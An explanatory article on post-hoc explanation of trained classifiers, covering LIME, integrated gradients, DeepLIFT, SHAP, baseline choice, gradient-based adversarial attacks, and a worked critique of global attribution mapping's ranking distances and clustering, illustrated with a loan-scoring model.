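# Global attribution mapping and adversarial attacks as ways of explaining a trained model

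## What it means to explain a trained model from the outside

Global attribution mapping and adversarial attacks are two techniques for working out what a trained machine-learning model depends on. Each yields a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour produced after training and without changing the model. Not every model needs one. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes inherently interpretable models, such as linear formulas and decision trees, from "black box" models, whose behaviour people can follow only with additional mathematical tools. Deep neural networks are the main example of black box models.

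From the outside, a trained classifier is a function. It takes a list of $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a number $f(x)$, the score for some class. A feature is one input variable, such as an applicant's income, a pixel or a word. A model with several classes returns several scores, and an explanation deals with them one at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) requires only that $f$ map inputs to numbers, so $f$ may be a deep network, an ensemble of decision trees or any other such function. Some methods need access to gradients or neuron activations inside the model, but they still report on its inputs and outputs.

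Suppose a bank uses a trained model to score loan applications. Its auditors could use attribution methods to find which features influenced last year's ten thousand decisions, and adversarial attacks to find what change to one application would have turned a refusal into an approval. The results may disagree, because a feature can account for most of a score even when small changes to it have no effect.

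### Local and global attribution

A local attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for a single prediction. A positive score marks a feature that pushed the output up, and a negative score marks one that pushed it down. A global attribution summarises feature scores over all or part of a dataset. Averaging local attributions can hide differences between cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) that features that matter globally may not matter for a particular case, and vice versa. If income decides half the applications and debt the other half, an average gives both features middling scores, which describe none of the applicants. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) proposed global attribution mapping (GAM), which addresses this problem by grouping similar local attributions and reporting one typical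 member per group.

Global attribution mapping (GAM) builds its explanations from local attributions, so any faults in them carry over. The concern is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. Ibrahim and colleagues used three local methods: LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

All three improve on an older practice carried over from linear models, where multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value gives that feature's contribution. The nearest equivalent of a coefficient in a deep network is the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable network to show how using the gradient in place of the coefficient can fail. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$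 is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ receives no credit even though the output depends only on $x$, a problem called saturation.

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model near one input with a linear model that a person can read. Ribeiro and colleagues first describe the input as a set of components that are either present or absent, for instance the words of a text or the patches of an image. The procedure then switches off random subsets of the components, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a linear function $g$ that minimises

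$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ records which components it kept, and $D$ is a distance. The weight $\pi_x$ gives copies closer to the original more influence, and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly that influence falls with distance. A cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps the result short, and those coefficients are the attribution. The procedure requires no access to the model's internals, so it works on any classifier. Its inventors acknowledge two weaknesses. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to $x$, no linear fit will be faithful, although the user can measure the fit's error on the sampled copies. The chosen components also may not be able to express the real reason for a prediction. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro",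 a list of present and absent patches cannot show that the sepia tone was the reason.

**Integrated gradients** keeps the gradient but collects it along a route instead of at one point. The route is the straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

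In the saturated example with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Its average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the scores over all features add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues, who named the property, found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5%. They advise users to check that the scores add up and to take more points if they do not.

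**DeepLIFT** (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) starts from the same comparison and avoids the long sum. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on a reference input, their word for a baseline, and record the activation of every neuron. They then run it on the actual input and work with the differences. If $\Delta t$ is the difference in the output and $\Delta x_i$ the difference in feature $i$, the contributions must satisfy

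$$\sum_{i} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t .$$

The method gives each connection a multiplier, which is the contribution divided by the input difference, and chains these multipliers backwards through the layers much as training chains derivatives. In the saturated network, the output changed by 1 while the input changed by 2, so the multiplier is one half, whereas the gradient is zero, and the contribution is again 1. A single backward pass produces scores for every feature.

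### Shapley values and SHAP

A fourth approach comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. The features become the players and the prediction becomes the payoff. Imagine starting from a state in which every feature is absent and adding the features one at a time, noting how far the output jumps when feature $i$ arrives. The jump depends on which features are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of arrival:

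$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a subset that excludes $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this approach into general use under the name SHAP. They observed that six existing methods belong to a single class, which each write the explanation as a sum of one term per feature, and proposed Shapley values as the common measure that those methods approximate. Calculating these values exactly requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ features, which is more than a million subsets for 20 features. KernelSHAP, one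 of their estimators, therefore samples subsets and fits a weighted linear model. It has the same form as LIME, but Sarpong and Commey stress that the weights are different, and only KernelSHAP's weights lead to Shapley values.

Two attribution methods can give scores that add up to the same total but divide it differently among the features. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, moving from the baseline $(0,0)$ to the input $(1,3)$ raises the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line between the two points and so sets the minimum alone. Shapley values give each feature half, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Even Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what fact about the model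 would settle it.

### Why someone has to choose a baseline

Crediting a feature means comparing the model's output with and without it, but most models have no way to represent a missing feature. A classifier with an income field, for example, needs a number in that field. A baseline supplies a number that stands for the feature's absence. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives a typical recent definition of a baseline as an uninformative reference input, such as a black image, to which the model assigns a score near zero.

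A near-zero score is not enough to make an input a suitable baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe an attack in which a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope brings its "elephant" score to zero. An attribution that used the altered photograph as a baseline would mix properties of that photograph with properties of the input. They therefore also ask that the baseline carry no signal. For images they use black, and for text they set the vectors that represent the words to zero, even though no real sentence corresponds to that. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or shuffled versions of the sequence itself.

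The choice of baseline can change an explanation even when the model and the prediction stay the same. Sarpong and Commey take the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients splits the credit equally. With baseline $(1,0)$, $x_2$ gets all the credit because $x_1$ no longer differs from its baseline value. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the formula into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients, so the score is zero wherever the distance is zero, whatever the gradients are. A black baseline therefore gives a black pixel no credit, even in a model that relies on dark regions.

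LIME also chooses a baseline when it switches a component off, although it does not use that term. The image version by Ribeiro and colleagues replaces absent patches with grey. Other common baselines are the average input, a blurred copy of the image, and an average over many examples from the training data. None is neutral in every task, so a reader of a table of feature scores needs to know the baseline as well as the method.

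### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack is a search for a perturbation, usually a small one, that changes the model's output. A perturbation here means any deliberate change to an input. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, review the main formulations. The one that matters most here uses the loss $J$, the quantity that training tries to make small and that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label $y$. The attacker keeps the model fixed, changes the input and tries to make the loss large:

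$$\max_{\delta}\; J(x_0 + \delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

The bound $\varepsilon$ limits how far the altered input may be from the original $x_0$. The attacker also chooses how to measure that distance. Two common choices are the largest change to any single feature and the straight-line length of the whole change.

For a network with known gradients, the standard search repeats what people usually call a projected gradient step:

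$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x_0,\varepsilon}\bigl\{\,x_t + \alpha\, \nabla_x J(f, x_t, y)\,\bigr\}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the input in that direction by a distance that $\alpha$ controls. If the result falls outside the permitted region around $x_0$, clipping brings it back, and the next step starts from the new point. A faster, cruder version takes a single step using only the sign of each gradient entry. A successful attack shows that a harmful change exists within the bound, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that none exists, since the search can stall before it reaches the worst case.

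Attacks differ in what the attacker wants and knows:

- An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack aims at one chosen class and raises that class's score, or equivalently steps down the loss for that label.
- A universal perturbation is one change $v$ that has the same effect on many different inputs, so that $f(x + v) \neq f(x)$ for most $x$. Finding it takes a collection of examples, but applying it to a new input takes no further search.
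- In a white-box attack the attacker has the architecture and the weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack only the outputs are available. The attacker can then train a substitute model and attack that, since inputs that fool one model often fool another.

Some adversarial attacks spread a faint change over the entire input. Others replace a limited region with a conspicuous pattern, such as a printed patch on clothing that hides its wearer from a person detector. Attacks of this second kind limit the area that can be changed, but not how much it can be changed.

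Adversarial attacks and attribution are closely related. Liu and colleagues note that the gradient of a class score identifies the features with the most influence near the current input, and that moving against this gradient is the most effective local way to lower the score. This makes it plausible to read feature scores off a successful attack, but those scores share the limits of gradients. In the saturated network at $x = 2$, an attack limited to changes of 0.1 cannot alter the output, while integrated gradients attributes the full output to $x$. The two results are compatible because $x$ explains the score relative to a baseline of zero, even though no nearby value of $x$ would change it.

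### Removing, randomising and searching

The literature uses the word "perturbation" for operations that support different conclusions. One of these is removal, which replaces a feature with a stand-in for absence and records the drop in score. The simplest form, occlusion, slides a blank patch across an image and records the drop at each position. Removal can miss features that are redundant with each other. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output reaches its maximum when either of two inputs equals 1. When both equal 1, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so a user might conclude that neither matters.

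Removing features also tends to create off-distribution inputs, which are unlike any in the model's data. If two features always have equal values in the data, an input with only one of them set to zero never occurs there, and training did not determine how the model should respond to it. The score may then fall more because the altered input is unusual than because the missing feature is important.

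Testing a model with random changes, such as repeatedly adding noise to every pixel or hiding random sets of patches, shows how its output varies on average in some region around the input. An adversarial search instead looks for any change within a set bound that alters the output as intended, so it finds an extreme case by design. The two results can differ without contradicting each other, because a model can keep the same output through thousands of random changes of a given size and still lose it to a single change of that size found by an optimiser.

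Real methods combine these operations. LIME chooses at random which components to remove. Meaningful perturbation uses optimisation to find a small region whose removal lowers the score most, and fills that region with stand-in values. For such hybrids, how the method selects a change is a separate question from what it puts in place of the original values.

### Attacking the model and attacking the explanation

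An adversarial attack can target either the model or its explanation. An attack on the model searches for a nearby input that produces a different output, and when the purpose is explanation, the change it finds is the evidence. An attack on the explanation tests the explanation method by searching for a nearby input that changes the attribution but not the output. Nielsen and colleagues require attributions to stay stable under small changes that don't affect the decision, and to change markedly when an attack has altered the decision.

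Existing methods can fail the first requirement badly. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which manipulated inputs produced arbitrary attribution maps with almost no change in the prediction, and Liu and colleagues add that an attacker can manipulate the prediction and its explanation together. An unstable attribution may come from a poor method, but it may also come from a model whose gradients change sharply between nearby inputs, in which case a faithful account of the gradients would change sharply too.

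## How global attribution mapping works

### What an average leaves out

The usual way to turn local attributions into a global one is to average them. Most tools drop the signs first, so that positive and negative scores do not cancel. For SHAP, let $\varphi_{ij}$ be the score of feature $j$ in case $i$, with $m$ cases in all. The mean absolute attribution of feature $j$ is

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\varphi_{ij}| ,$$

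and the explanation is a list of features in decreasing order of $I_j$. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, describe this as the common format for global SHAP explanations.

Suppose one feature scores 10 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest, while another scores 0.1 in every case. Both have a mean absolute attribution of 0.1, so the list ranks them equally. In a loan model, the first could be a past bankruptcy, which largely determines the decision for the few applicants who have one. The second could be the day of the week the application arrived. An auditor would want to treat these two features very differently.

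Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used lists of this kind in their work. Some had already noticed that the mean undercounts rare features with a large influence. Okeson and colleagues add that an average can hide how a model behaves for one group of people, such as older patients. They suggest looking at other statistics alongside the mean, such as the range, which is a feature's highest score minus its lowest. The range is 10 for bankruptcy and 0 for the day of the week, so it separates the two. But it would also be 10 if only one applicant in ten thousand had that score. The mean and the range also treat each feature separately, so they cannot show which features matter together in the same cases.

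Submodular-pick LIME (SP-LIME), the global extension of LIME, keeps whole explanations instead of averaging them. The user chooses how many explanations to read, and SP-LIME looks for the set of that size with the greatest coverage, which Ibrahim and colleagues describe as the total importance of the features in the set. Each feature counts once, however many of the selected explanations contain it, so a second explanation that uses the same features adds nothing. Suppose the user wants two explanations and there are three candidates, two that cite income and debt and one that cites bankruptcy. SP-LIME would pick the bankruptcy explanation and one of the other two. The user learns that the model has at least two kinds of reason. SP-LIME doesn't show how many applicants each one applies to, which could be 99% for one and 1% for the other, but GAM does.

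### From scores to weighted rankings

GAM starts from a table of local attributions with one row per case and one column per feature. Any local attribution method can produce the table. Ibrahim and colleagues intend GAM for features that mean something on their own, such as a mushroom's odour, rather than for pixels or sound samples.

The first step takes the absolute value of every score and divides it by the total for its row. If $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$ in one case, its weight is

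$$\sigma_w(i) = \frac{|s_i|}{\sum_k |s_k|} .$$

The scores $(-6, 3, 1)$ become the weights $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, which sum to 1. Ibrahim and colleagues normalise the scores this way so that the later comparison reflects the relative importance of features and not the scale of the original inputs.

GAM then ranks the features in each row by weight. An attribution $\sigma$ now gives each feature $i$ a rank $\sigma(i)$ and a weight $\sigma_w(i)$. Ibrahim and colleagues call the result a weighted conjoined ranking, "conjoined" because every ranking contains the same features.

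### Two distances between rankings

To group similar attributions, GAM needs a number for how far apart two of them are. Ibrahim and colleagues offer two formulas. The first builds on Kendall's tau distance, which counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in opposite orders. The weighted version for attributions $\pi$ and $\sigma$ is

$$d_K(\pi,\sigma) = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, I\bigl\{(\pi(i)-\pi(j))(\sigma(i)-\sigma(j)) < 0\bigr\}, \qquad w_i = \pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i).$$

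The indicator $I$ is 1 when the two rankings disagree about the order of features $i$ and $j$, and 0 when they agree. The weights make a disagreement about two important features count more than one about two negligible features.

Take three features and compare $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ with $(0.1, 0.3, 0.6)$. Multiplying the weights feature by feature gives $w = (0.06, 0.09, 0.06)$. The second ranking reverses the first completely, so all three pairs count:

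$$0.06 \times 0.09 + 0.06 \times 0.06 + 0.09 \times 0.06 = 0.0054 + 0.0036 + 0.0054 = 0.0144 .$$

The attributions $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$ have different weights but the same order, so no pair of features counts toward the distance, which is 0. Ibrahim and colleagues intend this result, because they treat attributions with the same order as expressing the same feature importance.

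The other formula is a weighted form of Spearman's rho squared, which uses how many places each feature moves:

$$d_S(\pi,\sigma) = \sum_{i} \pi_w(i)\,\sigma_w(i)\,\bigl(\pi(i)-\sigma(i)\bigr)^2 .$$

In the reversed example, the first and third features each move two places and the second doesn't move, so the distance is $0.06 \times 4 + 0.06 \times 4 = 0.48$. For the two attributions with the same order, the distance is again 0.

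Ibrahim and colleagues recommend Spearman for large problems. Kendall compares every pair of features, so its running time grows with the square of their number, while Spearman needs little more than a sort. They also favour Spearman because its values are larger and make differences "more pronounced". This is a weak reason, because the clustering only compares distances with one another, so multiplying them all by a constant would not change the clusters. Their statistical argument for Kendall, that it converges faster as a measure of correlation, concerns estimating a correlation from samples and has no obvious bearing on clustering. The Python package *GAM (Global Attribution Mapping)*, released by Capital One, where three of the four inventors worked, uses Spearman in its introductory example.

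### Clustering with K-medoids

GAM groups the attributions with K-medoids, an algorithm that divides a set of items into $K$ clusters and represents each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. It runs as follows:

1. Pick $K$ attributions at random as the first medoids.
2. Assign every attribution to the nearest medoid.
3. In each cluster, try every member as the medoid, add up its distances to the others, and keep the member with the smallest total.
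4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the clusters stop changing or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

A medoid is the attribution of a real case, so an auditor can pull the file of the applicant behind it. The better-known K-means algorithm represents a cluster by the average of its members, which may match no actual case. Ibrahim and colleagues also chose K-medoids because it accepts a distance between rankings, whereas K-means relies on straight-line distance.

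Because the algorithm starts from random medoids, two runs can give different clusters. When Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the process on a small dataset of iris flowers, the overall clusters stayed the same, though a few attributions that lay between two clusters moved from one to the other.

The user sets $K$. As a starting point, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest the silhouette score, which compares distances within clusters to distances between them. For one case, let $a$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its score is

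$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)} ,$$

which is close to 1 when the case sits well inside its cluster and negative when it is closer to another one. The user averages the scores over all cases for several values of $K$ and takes the value with the highest average. On the iris data the average was 0.65 for two clusters, 0.95 for three and 0.78 for four. A user who wants more detail can still choose a larger $K$.

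For each cluster, GAM reports the medoid's weights, the number of cases and a list of those cases, which form a subpopulation. *Global Attribution Mapping (GAM) and neural networks*, a post for a general audience by Ibrahim, Louie and Modarres, describes a hypothetical model that diagnoses flu. GAM might report that headache and fatigue matter most for some patients, and fever and sneezing for the rest. Doctors could then look up the patients in each group and ask what else they have in common.

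A rare reason may not get its own cluster. K-medoids chooses medoids to keep the total distance to them small, and a group with 1% of the cases contributes little to that total. With a small $K$, splitting a large group in two may reduce the total more than separating the rare group would.

### What GAM costs to run

Computing mean absolute attributions takes one pass through the table, whereas GAM needs the distance between every pair of cases. For the ten thousand loan decisions in the earlier example, that is about 50 million distances. With twenty features, computing each distance with the Kendall formula requires checking 190 pairs of features.

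Ibrahim and colleagues give the running time of one round of clustering as $O(n(n-K)^2)$ for $n$ cases, or roughly a trillion steps for ten thousand cases. The algorithm they print should need far fewer. Once the program has stored the distances, trying every member of every cluster as the medoid takes at most $n^2$ look-ups, or 100 million for ten thousand cases. Doubling the dataset still quadruples the memory needed to store the distances. Their experiments used one or two thousand cases, and a user with millions of predictions would have to run GAM on a sample.

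### What normalising throws away

The most important information that normalisation discards is the sign of each attribution. Suppose a high income raised an approved applicant's score by 6, a low income lowered a refused applicant's score by 6, and both applicants have attributions of 3 for debt and 1 for age. After normalisation their attributions are identical, so GAM puts both applicants in the same subpopulation. Income accounts for 60% of the attribution in both cases, but that figure does not show the refused applicant whether income helped or hurt.

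Mean absolute SHAP has the same gap, and Kim and colleagues prove that no one can fill it by reading direction off importance. They take two independent features with mean zero, the first of them symmetric around zero, and the model

$$f(X_1, X_2) = a\,\bigl(X_1^2 - \mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\bigr) + c\,X_2 .$$

If $a$ is large enough relative to $c$, the first feature has a higher mean absolute SHAP value than the second. But its coefficient in the best linear summary of the model is zero, because the output rises equally whether $X_1$ goes up or down from zero. The second feature is less important, but its effect has a clear direction.

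Unlike an average, GAM lists the members of each cluster, so an auditor can return to the original signed scores and check whether income pushed the prediction in the same direction for everyone in the group. The clustering doesn't make this likely, so the auditor has to check before saying anything about direction.

Normalising also discards the size of the scores. The rows $(6, 3, 1)$ and $(0.06, 0.03, 0.01)$ both become $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, although the features moved the output a hundred times further in the first case. With integrated gradients or DeepLIFT, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and dividing by the row total removes that information. In the bankruptcy example, if bankruptcy and the day of the week were the only two features, the 99% of applicants without a bankruptcy would have the scores $(0, 0.1)$ and therefore the weights $(0,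 1)$. GAM would assign 100% of the importance for these applicants to the day of the week, although it hardly moves the output.

### Is the Kendall distance a metric?

A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical items, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from $x$ to $z$ is never longer than going through a third point $y$. Ibrahim and colleagues state that both of their distances are metrics and cite work by Paul Lee and Philip Yu, but the printed formulas do not support the claim.

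The table below was calculated for this report from those formulas. It uses only two features, so each attribution is a pair of weights. For comparison, the last column gives the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.

| Attributions compared | Kendall | Spearman | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.0576 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
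| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.0024 | 0.402 | 1.18 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.0001 | 0.0198 | 1.96 |
| (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

Two different attributions, $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$, are at distance 0, which one could defend on the grounds that the formula compares orders and not weights. But the triangle inequality also fails. The Kendall distance from $(0.6, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.6)$ is 0.0576, while the distances through $(0.99, 0.01)$ add up to only $0 + 0.0024$. The Spearman formula fails at the same three points, since 0.48 exceeds $0 + 0.402$.

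The last two rows of the table are harder to defend. The attributions $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0.01, 0.99)$ are nearly opposite, since each gives almost all the weight to a different feature, while $(0.51, 0.49)$ and $(0.49, 0.51)$ are almost the same. Yet the distance from the Kendall formula is more than 600 times larger for the near-identical pair. The formula multiplies the two weights of each feature, so when a feature has a large weight in one attribution and a tiny weight in the other, the product is tiny and the strong disagreement adds almost nothing to the distance.

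The triangle inequality does hold for rankings with fixed weights. In *On a weighted generalization of Kendall's tau distance*, Piek and Petrov (2024) prove it for any non-negative weights on the pairs of items, and show that the distance is a metric exactly when all the weights are positive. If two rankings order a pair differently, any third ranking must order that pair differently from one of them. Each pair that adds its weight to the distance between the first two rankings therefore adds the same weight to the sum of their distances to the third. In GAM, a pair's weight depends on the attributions being compared. Two features in opposite order add 0.0576 to the distance between $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$, but only 0.0024 to the distance between $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$.

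Lee and Yu (2010), in *Mixtures of weighted distance-based models for ranking data*, proposed distances that weight ranks differently. Qian and Yu (2019), in *Weighted Distance-Based Models for Ranking Data Using the R Package rankdist*, restate the Kendall version with one list of weights and one central ranking, which together determine each item's weight in every comparison. Under those conditions, this version is a special case of Piek and Petrov's distance and satisfies the triangle inequality. GAM meets neither condition because it takes new weights from each pair of attributions. *The Weighted Kendall and High-order Kernels for Permutations* (2018) points out that an older weighted tau can give a different result when the two rankings trade places, because it takes its weights from only one of them. GAM's product of weights avoids this problem.

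Spearman's rho squared is not a metric even without weights, because it violates the triangle inequality. The distance from $(1,2,3)$ to $(2,1,3)$ is 2, and from $(2,1,3)$ to $(3,1,2)$ is also 2, but the distance from $(1,2,3)$ to $(3,1,2)$ is 6. The slides for Lee and Yu's talk label it "A distance but not a metric".

A distance that breaks the triangle inequality can still come close to satisfying it. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) studies several ranking distances that are "almost" metrics, meaning that the direct route is never longer than the detour by more than some fixed factor. GAM's Kendall distance does not meet this weaker standard, because the ratio of the direct route to the detour has no upper limit. The ratio is about 24 with $(0.99, 0.01)$ as the intermediate point and about 240 with $(0.999, 0.001)$.

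### Whether the clustering needs a metric

K-medoids does not need a metric. The algorithm only compares and adds distances, so it runs on any table of dissimilarities. Neither reassigning the cases nor updating the medoids can raise the total distance to the medoids, so the total must eventually stop falling. Wrongly calling a dissimilarity a "metric" would therefore not by itself be a reason to distrust GAM's clusters.

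Because the Kendall formula is not a metric, a small distance to the medoid does not show that the members of a cluster resemble one another or the medoid. With a metric, two cases that are each within distance $r$ of the medoid are within $2r$ of each other. Under the Kendall formula, $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$ are both within 0.0024 of the medoid $(0.99, 0.01)$, but they are 0.0576 apart.

The formulas also affect the weights that GAM reports. With two features, all attributions with the same order are at distance 0 from each other. In a cluster made up of $(0.99, 0.01)$, $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(0.55, 0.45)$, every member is therefore an equally good medoid. The order of the features is the same throughout the cluster, but the weights come from one arbitrary member, so GAM could report that the first feature has 99% of the importance or 55%, depending only on how the program breaks ties.

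This applies to the two-feature synthetic data on which Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM. They report a medoid with weights of 0.93 and 0.07. Other members of that cluster may well have had similar weights, but their distance from the medoid would have been 0 even if they had not. The silhouette score doesn't reflect such differences either. Barring exact ties and zero weights, splitting two-feature attributions by their order makes every distance within a cluster 0 and every distance between the clusters positive, so every case scores 1, the maximum. The score is therefore highest at $K = 2$ whenever both orders occur, whatever the weights are.

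With more features, exact ties between medoids become rarer, because fewer attributions share a complete order. A different fault then becomes more important. An attribution that puts nearly all its weight on one feature is close to everything under the Kendall formula, since each term multiplies the weights of two features and at least one of them is tiny. Consider a case with weights $(0.30, 0.45, 0.25)$ and two medoids:

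- $(0.25, 0.45, 0.30)$ is almost the same attribution with the two smaller weights swapped. Its Kendall distance from the case is 0.0056.
- $(0.97, 0.02, 0.01)$ gives almost everything to the first feature. Its distance is 0.0026.

With the Kendall formula, GAM would assign the case to the cluster in which the first feature has 97% of the importance. With the Spearman formula, the distances are 0.15 and 0.30, and GAM would assign the case to the other cluster, which is the sensible choice. This is a better reason to prefer Spearman than the size of its values.

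Both formulas fail when weights are zero. LIME produces exact zeros because it limits the number of non-zero coefficients, and integrated gradients gives a zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. Suppose one explanation has the weights $(0.6, 0.4, 0, 0)$ and another has $(0, 0, 0.6, 0.4)$. They have no feature in common, so every product of weights is 0, and both distances are 0. GAM would treat a refusal based on income and debt as identical to one based on bankruptcy and age.

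The bankruptcy example from the start has the same problem. With only the two features, an applicant with a bankruptcy has weights of about $(0.99, 0.01)$ and everyone else has $(0, 1)$. The Kendall distance between them is 0, so GAM could not use it to separate the 1% from the 99%. The Spearman distance is about 0.01, which is small but enough to tell them apart. In a realistic model, differences in the weights of other features might separate the groups anyway.

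These results apply to the formulas as printed, and an implementation may differ. The introduction to Capital One's package does not give the formula behind its Spearman setting, but the package reads attributions from a CSV file, so a user can test it on a few of these pairs.

The simplest fix is to use the Manhattan distance, which Ibrahim and colleagues replaced when they adapted K-medoids to rankings. It is a metric, and in the table it puts the opposite attributions furthest apart and the near-identical ones closest together. A plain list of attributions consists of the weights, which determine the ranks. This answers Ibrahim and colleagues' objection that clustering such lists ignores the information in the ranks and weights. Comparing ranks does have one advantage, because ranks stay the same if a local method exaggerates large scores without changing their order. GAM loses part of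 this advantage when it multiplies by the weights again.

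## Turning an attack on one input into feature scores

Global attribution mapping accepts local attributions from any method, including adversarial attacks. Suppose an attack can alter any of the features and looks for the smallest change that turns an approved loan application into a refusal. If nearly all of the change falls on income, lowering income must reduce the approval score more than an equally large change to any other feature would, so the model depends on income for applicants like this one. An attack-based explanation therefore scores each feature by how far the attack moved it.

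A feature that the attack leaves unchanged may still matter a great deal to the model, because a smaller change to other features may have been enough to alter the output. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the attacker measures size.

### A linear model with two features

Let the bank's model be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2 - 2 ,$$

where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, each in some fixed unit, and the bank approves when the score is positive. An applicant with $(1, 4)$ scores 5. Measured from a zero baseline, income contributes $3 \times 1 = 3$ and savings contribute $1 \times 4 = 4$. The two add up to 7, the difference between 5 and the baseline score of $-2$. Savings account for more of the score than income does.

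To bring the score down to 0, an attack needs a change $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$ with $3\delta_1 + \delta_2 = -5$. Infinitely many changes satisfy this. The attacker picks the smallest, and which one is smallest depends on the norm used to measure size.

| Score | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from a zero baseline | 3 | 4 |
| Smallest change, Euclidean norm | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Smallest change, maximum norm | −1.25 | −1.25 |
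| Smallest change, sum norm | −1.67 | 0 |

The Euclidean norm measures the straight-line length of the change. The smallest change under this norm is proportional to the weights, so income moves three times as far as savings. The maximum norm is the size of the largest single movement. Once one feature has moved by 1.25, moving the other by the same amount does not increase the norm, so both move equally and the sizes give no information about the weights. The sum norm adds up the sizes of the movements, so the smallest change moves only the feature with the largest weight.

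None of the three attacks ranks savings above income, although savings contributed more to the score. An attack measures sensitivity, or how fast the score falls as a feature changes, whereas a contribution also depends on how far the feature is from its baseline. Contributions help an applicant understand why they were approved, while sensitivities show which changes would put the approval at risk.

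The scores also depend on the units of each feature. If the bank recorded savings in units ten times as large, the applicant's value would be 0.4 and the weight 10. The contribution would still be 4 and every decision would stay the same, but the smallest Euclidean change would become about $(-0.14, -0.46)$, so savings would now move more than income. Pixels all share one scale, so this problem mostly affects tables whose columns measure different kinds of quantities.

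The permitted range of feature values also affects the scores. All three attacks in the table push income below zero, which no applicant's file would show. If the search must keep income at or above 0, the smallest change under all three norms is $(-1, -2)$. Income falls to its limit and savings make up the rest, which reverses the ranking of the two features.

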